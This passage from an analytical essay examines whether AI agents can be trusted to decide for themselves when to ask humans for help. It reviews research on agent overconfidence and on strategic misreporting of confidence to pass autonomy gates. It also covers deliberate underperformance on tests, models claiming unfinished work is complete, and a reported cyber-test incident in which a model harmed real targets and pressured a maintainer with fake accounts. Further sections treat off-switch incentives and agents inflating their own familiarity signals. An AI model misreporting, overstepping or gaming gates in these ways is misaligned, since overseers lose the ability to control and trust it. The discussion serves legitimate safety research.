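Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of asking. The model then chose correctly in nearly every test, including those with film ratings, which it had not seen in training, and those with cost ratios from 2 to 50.

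Without the hints, the share of right choices fell to about 84%. The model still followed the worked answer and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The made-up figures were harmless at extreme cost ratios. At a ratio of 2, for example, where an error counts as twice as bad as a question, the threshold for acting is 50%, and any figure between 75% and 85% is above it. At a ratio of 4, where the exact accuracy mattered, the model made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time.

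The hints were a kind of counted familiarity that someone else had worked out for the model from past records. In training, the model learned how to use that number but not how to produce it. This is still useful for a hospital that keeps good records of the robot's deliveries, but it doesn't help in situations without records, which are the ones for which the hospital wanted a report.

### A hundred coding tasks

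Kaddour and colleagues tested whether agents can predict their success on long tasks. They took 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent changes an existing software project and hidden tests check the result. The changes averaged 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%.

A second copy of the same model then estimated the chance of success at different points:

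- before the work, when it could read the task and the project's files;
- a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, when it could also see the attempt so far;
- after the work, when it could read the finished change.

In a variation on the last of these, the researchers told the model to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The estimating copy could read and search files but not run code, so it couldn't see test results, though an agent at work would normally run some tests.

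| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Estimate after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 62% | 53% | 64% |
| AUROC after | 58% | 51% | 55% |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 55% | 57% | 64% |

All three models were far too confident. Of all their predictions about failed attempts, 62% put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of their predictions about successful attempts put it below 30%.

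Discrimination was also poor. The figures are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks, and the plausible range for GPT-5.2-Codex's 62% is 50% to 75%. Suppose 62% is right and the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width. A gate that lets through a fifth of the 65 failures would then let through about a third of the 35 successes. The agent would make about 25 changes alone, and about half of them would be wrong.

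Seeing the finished work didn't help the models judge it. If anything, they were slightly better at telling successes from failures beforehand, though the differences are too small to be sure. In one task, the agent had to add a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimated chance of success was 45% beforehand, because the exact name of the setting would be hard to find. It rose to 82% once there was a tidy-looking change to read, but the change failed. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible result draws the model's attention away from what made the task difficult.

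The estimates made during the work fell as the attempt went on, whether it succeeded or failed. Claude Opus 4.5's average dropped from 58% to 37% to 17%, which left it too pessimistic near the end, and its confidence fell slightly further in the attempts that succeeded. A gate that called a person whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted successful attempts about as often as failed ones. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 49% to 64% between the first and second checkpoints and stayed there.

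### Asking for bugs

Reviewers were best calibrated when told to look for bugs. In a task about a library catalogue, an ordinary reviewer approved a one-line change with 85% confidence. A reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the change a 25% chance of success. The change failed. Across all failed attempts, the instruction reduced the share that reviewers rated at least 70% likely to succeed from 72% to 45%. It also raised the cost of a review from 23 cents to 52.

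For GPT-5.2-Codex, this was only a general drop in confidence. Its estimates fell by 12 points for failures and 11 for successes, so they separated the two no better than before. A standard statistical correction, fitted to the outcomes, improved its calibration far more, reducing the average error to 1 point. Because the estimates barely distinguish successes from failures, the correction probably moves nearly all of them close to 35%. At a threshold of 75%, the corrected agent would then ask about every task. That would be safe, and probably right for an agent that fails two times in three, but it would save people no work.

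The other two models may have become somewhat better at distinguishing their failures from their successes. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell by 16 points for failures and 8 for successes, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 18 and 5. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own.

A hospital that trusts several models when they agree could still be misled. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the work began about whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When instructed to look for problems, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal that a situation is unfamiliar, but these models mostly made the same overoptimistic predictions.

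More capable models have come out since, but a higher success rate does not by itself improve discrimination. It does narrow the gap between prediction and achievement, because a model that always says 73% is well calibrated once it succeeds 73% of the time. In August 2026, Lin and colleagues reported experiments with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of the current step. This baseline resembles the simple heuristic that beat the sophisticated detectors in CoinRun. Lin and colleagues also found that combining all the steps into one figure hid overconfidence late in the tasks.

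Some evidence suggests that an estimator trained on past outcomes does better than an agent's plain statement. Shaikh tested a small coding model that could hand over to a larger one partway through an answer. The estimator used a record of which earlier answers had turned out right, along with signals such as how sure the model was of each next word. It became better at telling right answers from wrong ones as the answer went on, and at equal cost this gave better results than waiting for a complete answer before choosing a model. The test covered only one pair of small models, but it suggests that a useful signal may exist even where the agent's own words don't convey it. Premise 4 looks false on the evidence so far if it is read as a claim about what agents simply state about long tasks.

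### One per cent at a time

Long tasks are difficult partly because each added step is another chance to fail. If each step works 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that 100 steps all work is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For a 90% chance of finishing, each step would have to work about 99.9% of the time.

Small errors in the estimates also grow over many steps, as they did in R-MAX's 20-move plans. If the robot estimates that each step succeeds 99.5% of the time and the true rate is 99%, its predicted completion rate for 100-step deliveries is 61%, but the actual rate is 37%. A gate that checks each step separately against a 98% threshold would approve all 100 steps without asking for help, even though the delivery will probably fail.

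Real steps are rarely independent, since each one builds on the results of earlier ones. Lin and colleagues measured this in agents' records and found that errors at different steps were related. They also show that good calibration at each step does not guarantee good calibration for the whole task. Three imaginary robots, each with a 99% success rate at every step, illustrate how large the difference can be:

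- One has independent errors and finishes 37% of its deliveries.
- One has a bad map on 1% of days, when every step fails, and no errors on other days. It finishes 99%.
- One makes exactly one error in every delivery, at a random step. It finishes none.

All three are perfectly calibrated if they report 99% before each step. To give the right chance for the whole delivery when multiplied, each estimate would have to be the chance that the step works given that all the earlier steps worked. The robot with the bad map would then report 99% for its first step and 100% for the rest, which gives the correct 99%.

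If errors are reversible, a person can limit the damage by checking the work regularly. When steps are independent, a stretch of ten has a 90% chance of being free of errors, and a check at the end of each stretch keeps an error from spoiling the next one. A check ten steps later doesn't help if the error can't be undone, as with a fall on the stairs.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Most users of programming agents see the agent sometimes stop to ask a question, but never see it state a probability. Anthropic studied half a million interactive Claude Code sessions and found that, on complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic trains the agent to ask when a task is ambiguous.

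Anthropic also looked at why the agent stopped, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common reasons were:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

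Most of these stops concern what the user wants or what the agent lacks. None of the listed reasons is that the agent doubts it can do the work, so the stops are evidence about a different ability from the one Kaddour and colleagues tested. The agent's questions are still valuable, because even a perfectly competent agent can't guess a password or a preference.

Frequent questions also don't show that the agent asks at the right moments. Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions, would get 20 of them wrong, and asks about 40. Its rate of asking is 4% whether it chooses well and asks about all 20, or chooses at random and asks, on average, about fewer than one of them. Asking more on complex tasks doesn't show good timing either, since an agent that asked at random with a fixed probability per step would also ask more questions on longer tasks.

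To tell these agents apart, researchers need to know what would have happened if the agent had not asked, and whether it should have asked when it didn't. Usage records don't show either, but an experiment can show both by hiding a piece of information that the agent needs. HiL-Bench did this, and most of the leading models failed by never asking.

People may nevertheless take the questions as a sign that the agent recognizes its limits. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so Anthropic thinks many of them were still paying attention. Letting the agent run and interrupting it when necessary is a reasonable way to supervise software, where a person can usually undo a mistake, but it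 relies on the person noticing what the agent failed to ask about.

### When conduct departs from the stated judgement

A correct self-assessment makes an agent safer only if it affects what the agent does. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had internet access and that the usual safeguards against hacking misuse were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

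Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were only part of the test, and justified this with invalid arguments. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly.

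In these experiments, the model could answer a direct question correctly and then act on a different view of its situation. A robot might likewise agree, when asked, that it doesn't know the east wing, and still drive into it because its plan treats the delivery as routine. A gate based on a model's reports therefore depends on the model acting in line with them. The experiments concerned harm rather than competence, though, and few agents work with their safeguards off on a task that calls for hacking.

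This is a reason to put the gate outside the agent. A separate program that asked Mythos 5 before each action whether the action would harm real people, and blocked it if the answer was yes, would probably have stopped many of the simulated attacks. The hospital could likewise have a separate program ask the robot for its chance of success before each risky move and phone the porter if the answer is too low. The robot would no longer have to act on its own doubts, but its freedom to act would depend directly on its answers, so this would work only as long as it answered honestly.

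## Incentives to misreport familiarity

A separate program can enforce a threshold for acting alone, but it can't make the robot's reports true. Premise 5 is that the agent does not distort the signal. Suppose the hospital lets the robot act alone whenever it reports at least a 90% chance of success, and the robot reports 90% for deliveries that it completes only 40% of the time. Most of these deliveries fail whatever the reason for the false reports, but the remedy depends on the reason.

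A delivery robot that reports 90% familiarity when 40% would be accurate may be making an honest error, with 90% as its best estimate. It may also have a habit of overclaiming because its training rewarded finished deliveries but not calls to the porter. Or it may be misreporting strategically, because a report of 40% would stop it from acting alone, which serves its goals. Better information about its own failures would help with an honest error, and different rewards would help with a habit. A strategic robot may already have an accurate estimate, and may report it only while doing so serves its goals.

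### Telling the causes apart

These causes lead to different predictions about what happens when the circumstances of the report change.

| Test | Honest error | Overclaiming habit | Strategic misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the report's effect on the agent's freedom | No change | Little change | More honest reports |
| Ask again directly, with nothing at stake | Same wrong answer | Often the right answer | Often the right answer |
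| Compare the report with internal signs of confidence | They agree | The report is higher | The report is higher |

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, measured how an incentive affects the confidence a language model reports in its answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions. When they asked directly, the model's confidence averaged 82% and its accuracy 73%. When they put it in a game where an agent earns a fee each time a user delegates a task to it, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. The incentive therefore accounts for about half of the overconfidence in the game. Among answers with a reported confidence of 90% or more, 87% were right outside the game and 74% inside it.

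This is good evidence that a model can misreport strategically when its role rewards doing so. The researchers supplied the incentive, though, so it isn't evidence that models aim to misreport in ordinary work.

Much of the overconfidence in coding agents can be explained without an incentive to misreport. The reviewers that overrated finished code were separate copies of the model, and the experiment didn't give them more freedom for higher estimates. Wording alone can also make reports inaccurate. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted a sentence expressing confidence or doubt into models' reasoning and observed whether they answered alone or delegated to a tool. Across 18 experiments, the median difference in delegation rates between the two sentences was about 21 percentage points. Whether a model changed its behaviour on a problem was only weakly related to whether it could solve that problem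 unaided.

Models may learn to overclaim from the way developers train them on problems with checkable answers. A right answer typically scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and none for abstaining. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 changed almost nothing, which looks more like habit than strategy, because a strategic agent would abstain more often as the penalty rose. In a similar test, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models to use their stated confidence to decide whether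 to abstain, and that made almost no difference either.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes the habit in long projects. Claude Opus 4.5 often claimed to have finished large tasks when it had skipped the harder parts, but when asked "did you complete the full instructions?", it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. The post attributes this mainly to the rewards given in training for work that is hard to check, and doubts that the model was pursuing a coherent hidden goal. This is one user's account of unusually demanding work with models that have since been replaced, but the behavior fits the prediction for a habit well.

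A developer could also compare a model's reports with its internal confidence signals. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that artificially strengthening these signals made models abstain less, while weakening them had the opposite effect. The signals can be wrong too, as the "known entity" feature sometimes is.

None of these tests can completely rule out misreporting. Plaut points out that moving from supervised to unsupervised work is itself a distribution shift that could trigger bad behaviour in an agent that only appeared to be aligned. If such an agent believes that a test will affect its later freedom, it still has an incentive to misreport during the test. Finding a difference between the two conditions is therefore much stronger evidence of misreporting than finding none is of honesty.

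### What a false report costs

A designer can try to make honesty pay by scoring each report against the outcome. The Brier score charges the square of the difference between the reported probability and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Suppose the robot's true chance is 40%. If it reports 0.4, its expected cost is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. If it reports 0.9, the expected cost is 0.4 × 0.1² + 0.6 × 0.9² = 0.49. In general, when the true chance is p, a report of r has an expected cost of

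(r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The robot's report doesn't affect the second term, so lying raises its expected penalty by (r − p)², or 0.25 here. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that a truthful report always has a better expected score than any other.

The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that a robot gets its best expected score only by reporting its honest estimate of its chance of success. The score loses this property once the report also determines whether the robot may act alone. Suppose the robot must report at least 0.9 to act alone, and acting alone is worth v to it, in the same units as the score. It then gains by reporting 0.9 whenever v is more than 0.25 if its chance of success is 40%, or more than 0.01 if its chance is 80%. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if an agent values approval, no strictly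 proper score stays strictly proper when approval depends on the report.

Replacing the sharp threshold with a gradual one doesn't help. Suppose the robot's chance of acting alone equals its report r, and acting alone is worth 0.1. If its chance of success is p, its best report maximizes 0.1r − (r − p)². That report is p + 0.05, which is 5 points too high. The hospital could subtract the 5 points, but a robot with a 40% chance of success would still act alone almost half the time.

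A sharp threshold can still work if the designer raises it to allow for false reports. Suppose the hospital wants to let the robot act alone when its true chance is at least 70%, and acting alone is worth 0.04 to the robot. The hospital should set the threshold at 0.7 + √0.04 = 0.9. Robots with a true chance between 70% and 90% then report exactly 90%, while those below 70% would lose more by lying than they would gain. The threshold leads to the right decision every time, although many of the reports are false.

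This requires the designer to know how much the agent values freedom, and it fails if that value is too high. With a minimum chance of 70%, the maximum penalty for a false claim of certainty is 0.3² = 0.09. With the 99.99% that the stairs might require, it is 0.0001², or one hundred-millionth. The Brier score therefore deters inflated reports least in the situations where a hospital most needs to prevent them.

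The logarithmic score penalizes this exaggeration more heavily than the Brier score does. If the robot reports a chance of success r, its penalty is −ln r after a success and −ln(1 − r) after a failure, so a confident report followed by a failure brings a very large penalty. A robot with a 99% chance of success that claims 99.99% raises its expected penalty by about 0.036, roughly 370 times the increase under the Brier score. The robot still gains by lying if being allowed to act alone is worth more to it than that increase.

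The hospital could also compare the robot's reports with its record. Lovén and colleagues show that the number of observations needed grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the inflation. By their formula, about 24 deliveries are enough to detect an inflation of 50 points with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss, but detecting 1 point can take about 60,000. A poor record also doesn't show whether the cause was an honest error, a habit or a strategy.

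### Inflated reports without a liar

Lovén and colleagues' experiment shows how selection alone can produce inflated reports. They generated up to 32 answers to each of 100 tasks with a small language model and computed a confidence for each answer from the probabilities the model gave its words. A program then picked the answer with the best total of Brier score and a bonus for clearing a threshold.

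Without the bonus, choosing the best of 32 answers halved the average Brier loss. With the largest bonus, the selected answers' loss was 41% higher than without the bonus. On tasks where the model's real success rate was below the 70% threshold, 66% of the selected confidences fell between 70% and 80%, compared with 19% without selection. Two other models showed the same pattern.

No model in this experiment knew about the bonus or had anything to gain. The selection process kept whichever answers cleared the gate. Training on rewards also strengthens whatever scores well, so it could plausibly create a habit of overclaiming, but Lovén and colleagues did not test that.

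Concern for its reputation may not keep an agent honest, even when it deals with the same user repeatedly. Arghal and colleagues analysed a two-round game in which the user doesn't know how honest or able the agent is. They proved that consistently honest reporting is not an equilibrium, meaning that some agent would gain by departing from it. If the user believed every report, they would blame a failure after a confident report on bad luck, so the agent could bluff without penalty.

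A language model also played the agent and was told its true chance of success, so any overclaiming was not an honest error. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It bluffed in this way more often when the current fee mattered more than future ones. Still, it bluffed less than the theory predicts, apparently because it underestimated how much the user trusted it.

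The researchers calculated that this behaviour would eliminate 68% of what the user could gain by delegating to an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the agent bluffed could recover less than a third of the loss, because they could discount every confident report but couldn't tell which ones were bluffs.

### Training for honest reports

Training can correct honest errors and overclaiming habits, at least when the report has no other consequences. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to give an answer and a confidence. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier penalty on the confidence in either case. If the model reports its confidence honestly, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. The model therefore does best by giving its most probable answer and reporting its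 true confidence.

One set of questions required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. Average calibration error on these questions was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, while accuracy was almost the same, at 62% and 63%. Discrimination also improved, from an AUROC of 50% to 69%. On unfamiliar kinds of question, calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still too large for a gate with a high threshold.

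The reward for being right is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model can score perfectly by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a small model trained that way had almost no calibration error and an accuracy of about zero. The logarithmic score best deters false claims of certainty, but even with the reward for being right, it can teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

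Mohamadi and colleagues trained models to abstain instead of reporting a number. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer lost λ points, so answering had a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeded λ/(1 + λ). On logic puzzles, a small model trained with no penalty gave about 15% wrong answers. With penalties of 1 to 5, this fell below 2%, and the models abstained far more on hard puzzles than on easy ones. At λ = 20, the model abstained on every puzzle. On harder mathematics problems, a penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers from 11% to 3%, but the model abstained about a third of the time.

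This suggests that a habit of overclaiming can be corrected. But in both experiments, the model gained nothing from autonomy beyond its reward for right answers. Such a gain would change which report earns the model the most, as the scoring-rule argument shows. Good calibration in these tests is therefore weak evidence that a model would report its familiarity accurately when the report decides whether it may act alone.

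One remedy is to reward the report separately from the work. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains a model to write a second output reporting whether it followed its instructions. The reward for this confession depends only on its honesty, and admitting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the original work. Barak and colleagues concede that a model could sometimes fool the judge of its confessions. But if a lie fools the judge half the time and the judge accepts a true confession more than half the time, the model earns more reward by being honest. They expect true confessions to be easier to write and check than good solutions to hard tasks.

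After this training, models that had misbehaved were more likely to admit it and to say that it broke an instruction. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which models gave wrong answers on purpose after reading that a score above 50% would prevent their deployment. Most of the apparent failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted to the wrong answers but not to the reason for them. The reason matters for a gate because a robot that got lost needs a better map, while one that pretended to be lost needs much closer supervision.

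Lovén and colleagues propose a similar separation for gates, in which one part of the system chooses the action and a critic that gets no reward from autonomy reports the chance of success. The critic needs the information the agent has about its own competence, which OpenAI's method provides by having the same model write the confession. But if that model has come to value autonomy for its own sake, and a gate acts on its confession, it still has an incentive to misreport even when the confession is rewarded separately.

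*Spilling the Beans* (2025) tries to uncover such motives by training models on 770 short exchanges in which they truthfully say whether an earlier factual answer was right. The aim is for this honesty to carry over to questions about hidden objectives. This is reasonable to try, but a model loses nothing by admitting a mistake about history, whereas admitting a hidden objective could prevent it from pursuing that objective.

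### Plaut's reply

Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would misreport its familiarity. He replies that developers should train agents to be uncertain about their true objective, which gives them a reason to ask, because the answer tells them more about that objective.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an agent like this has a reason to defer. A robot that aims only to do what is best for a person is considering an action, but it doesn't know how much the person would value the result. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person approve it or switch the robot off.

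Suppose clearing away the tray on the hospital floor is worth +10 if it is rubbish and −20 if it is a sterile kit, and the robot assigns a 60% probability to its being rubbish. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot asks, the porter approves only if the tray is rubbish, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses what is best for them, deferring is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome.

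The porter's decision is valuable because it depends on what is on the tray. A lightning strike would also stop the robot, but it is equally likely whether or not the tray holds rubbish, so the robot still has a reason to avoid lightning.

This robot has no incentive to exaggerate its familiarity with trays, because if a false report let it act alone, it would get −2 instead of 6. The hospital therefore wouldn't need a scoring rule to discourage exaggeration.

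A robot whose only goal is a clear floor gets 10 from removing the tray, whatever is on it. If the porter approves 60% of the time, asking is worth 6 and acting alone is worth 10, so this robot gains by overstating its familiarity. The off-switch game assumes that the robot shares the person's interests. Plaut's reply therefore works only if training produces a robot that aims to do what the porter wants and is unsure what that is. Ordinary training doesn't reliably do this, as the CoinRun agent that ran to the wall shows. And if Redwood Research is right that current models' overclaiming comes from a patchwork of learned habits, those models may not take the value of asking into account at all.

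### When the robot stops asking

The incentive to ask also shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the tray is rubbish, acting at once is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7, and asking is worth 9.9. The robot therefore clears the tray without asking if the time and trouble of a call outweigh the gain of 0.2. It does the same calculation whether or not the 99% is warranted, so it cannot tell if the right estimate would have been 60%, which would make asking worth 8 more than acting alone.

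A porter who makes mistakes weakens the incentive further. If the porter gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, asking is worth about 9.4 to the robot that is 99% sure, so it does better by acting alone even if calls are free. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also considers a robot that can't always trust the person to be rational. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer: Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

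One objection is that the robot's prior, its beliefs before it sees any evidence, may be misspecified. If the prior assigns zero probability to sterile kits being on the floor, the robot expects to gain nothing by asking about trays. It would also treat a porter's refusal as a mistake. The bar-fight learner failed in the same way when it didn't consider a second instigator.

Designers could respond by giving the robot a broader prior, but this can make it less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced its usefulness, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves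 that when the person is not fully rational, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper raises, but does not answer, the question of whether designers could choose priors that favour deferring.

Another objection is that deference is temporary. After enough trays of rubbish, the robot will think it has learned what it needs and stop asking. Supporters can reply that a hospital wants this if the robot has learned correctly, since premise 3 requires calls to become rare. If the 99% is accurate, acting alone loses only 0.2 per tray on average compared with a free call. Acting alone becomes a problem when the robot is wrong about how much it has learned, and language-model agents are often overconfident about long tasks.

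In the game Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study, the robot can learn about its objective only from the person's decision. They note that if the robot could also learn from other sources, it might have a reason to disable the off switch, gather that information and then decide for itself. They leave this harder version of the problem, along with misspecified models, to later work.

A designer can avoid some of these problems by not letting the agent decide whether a question is worth asking. Plaut's example is the mentor algorithm, which asks for help in unfamiliar states no matter how confident the default policy is. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent weighs the value of its plans, but safe experience alone can't make it rule out disaster. Both approaches can require a very large number of requests for help. The mentor algorithm also needs distances that the agent can't manipulate. Even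 if the distances are correct, the agent's choices affect which situations become familiar.

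## How an agent's own choices change what looks familiar

An agent can influence the gate without reporting anything. Even if a program computes the familiarity signal from the agent's experience, the agent's own moves produce most of that experience. Premise 5 therefore also has to hold for signals the agent doesn't report.

### 450 trips past the recovery room

This influence does less harm than one might expect when familiarity comes from a table of counts. The robot can raise a move's count only by making that move, and each time it learns something about the result. The KWIK guarantee of Li and colleagues still holds when the learner's own choices determine its inputs. So if the robot deliberately raises one count to 450, its estimate for that move will be as accurate as if the count had reached 450 by chance.

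A robot can make a route familiar by using it often, even if nobody has approved the route. Suppose a hospital lets its delivery robot drive around a new wing for a month before any patients arrive, and switches on the familiarity gate only on opening day. During that month, the robot finds a corridor that shortens most deliveries and uses it 450 times. The corridor passes a room where patients will recover from surgery, and no porter would send a delivery robot that way once they are there.

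| What the gate counts | Count for the corridor | Threshold | First delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| All visits | 450 | 450 | The robot drives through alone |
| Visits where a porter chose the move | 0 | 1 | The robot phones the porter |

The porter picks another route, so the corridor's vetted count stays at 0 and the gate stays shut there.

The two counts differ only if the robot can gather experience without a porter. If the gate had been on from the start, the robot would have phoned before its first trip down the corridor, and both counts would have stayed at 0. But robots gather unvetted experience in trial runs, in simulators and whenever someone switches the gate off to save time. A careless choice of what to count has a similar effect. If the gate counts visits to junctions instead of junction-move pairs, a hundred approved right turns at a junction also make the left turn there look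 familiar.

### What published algorithms count

R-MAX counts every try toward familiarity, no matter who chose it. Plaut and colleagues' mentor algorithm is at the other extreme and counts only vetted states. Even a spot check in a familiar state adds nothing to its list of vetted states.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent updates its beliefs about the world after every step, but updates its beliefs about the mentor only after steps where the mentor chose the action. This seems sensible, since a robot can learn from its own actions that a lift is slow. However, their main safety theorem covers only events that have never happened, so an event loses that protection once it has happened, no matter who caused it. If a porter once sends the robot past the recovery room in an emergency, the theorem no longer applies to the robot going there on an ordinary day.

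Cohen and Hutter answer this by applying the theorem to a different event, in which the agent takes an action that the mentor would never take given everything that has happened so far. The mentor can't set a precedent for that event. If the agent's world-models are rich enough to represent it, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause it. An emergency trip then doesn't set a precedent for an ordinary one.

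*Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) compared learned novelty signals based on visited and vetted experience. A student agent had to cross a small grid with pits and could ask a teacher for a limited number of moves. Some students judged novelty by random network distillation (RND), training its predictor on everything they experienced. Others trained the predictor only on states where the teacher had given advice.

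In one scenario, the teacher arrived 25,000 steps into a run of 100,000. By then the students had settled on poor policies. Students whose signal depended on all their experience failed to learn from the teacher because the grid already looked familiar. Students that used a measure of their own uncertainty also failed to learn from the teacher. The students that counted only advice asked for help and improved.

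When the teacher was there from the start, students that counted only advice learned about as well as students that counted all experience. Across five simplified Atari games, with the smaller of two advice budgets, students that counted only advice finished on average 20% above a baseline that asked at every step until its budget ran out, compared with 17% for students that counted all experience. These results are indirect evidence about safety, because the experiments measured how fast the students learned, and a fall into a pit only ended the attempt.

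Agents built on language models often keep records of their earlier runs and consult them on new tasks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that errors in those records carry over to later tasks. In a driving test, an agent did better when its memory held the correct trajectories instead of the ones it had produced. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which an agent infers a faulty rule from its runs, acts on it, and then infers it again from the runs that the rule shaped. If a gate measured familiarity by similarity to stored runs, each repetition would make the mistake look more familiar.

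### Becoming familiar without a visit

With a learned signal, the robot can also raise the familiarity of places it has never been. In the earlier example, a junction with a blue floor and a glass door had a pseudo-count of 14.7 after 100 observations, none of which included both. Suppose the robot now makes 100 more observations, all of blue floors without a glass door. The model's probability for a blue floor rises from 20/100 to 120/200, and for a glass door it falls from 30/100 to 30/200. For the unvisited junction, ρ is now 0.09 and ρ′ about 0.0928, so the pseudo-count is

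0.09 × (1 − 0.0928) / (0.0928 − 0.09) ≈ 28.7,

using the unrounded value of ρ′. A gate with a threshold of 20 would have been shut at that junction before and would now be open. A table of counts would still show 0.

The representation can also change. If the gate measures distances in an embedding taken from the policy's own network, every update to the policy may move all the pictures and merge some previously distinct ones. A list of vetted pictures doesn't prevent this, because the porter's answers remain correct but the gate now measures the distance from new pictures to the vetted ones differently. Freezing the embedding before the robot starts work stops further changes but keeps any existing merges.

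### Rewarding robots that rarely call

The robot can inflate its own familiarity without having a hidden goal. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how ordinary training can lead a learner to cause auto-induced distributional shift, a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. In one of their examples, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by driving away the users who are hard to predict.

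A robot scored on how few calls it makes is in a similar position. It can reduce its calls by learning more from each one, or by repeating solo trips until the corridors it uses most pass the familiarity threshold. Such a shift in inputs isn't always bad, as Krueger and colleagues stress. A robot that keeps to approved routes also changes its own inputs and calls less, which the hospital would welcome.

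They describe incentives with a few terms:

- An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score.
- It is hidden if the learner wouldn't acquire the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Otherwise it is revealed.
- A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

Incentives can stay hidden for a long time, then appear when a designer changes the training method. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which each agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 1/2 and raises its next reward by 1. The researchers set the agents to maximize only the current reward, so they should never cooperate.

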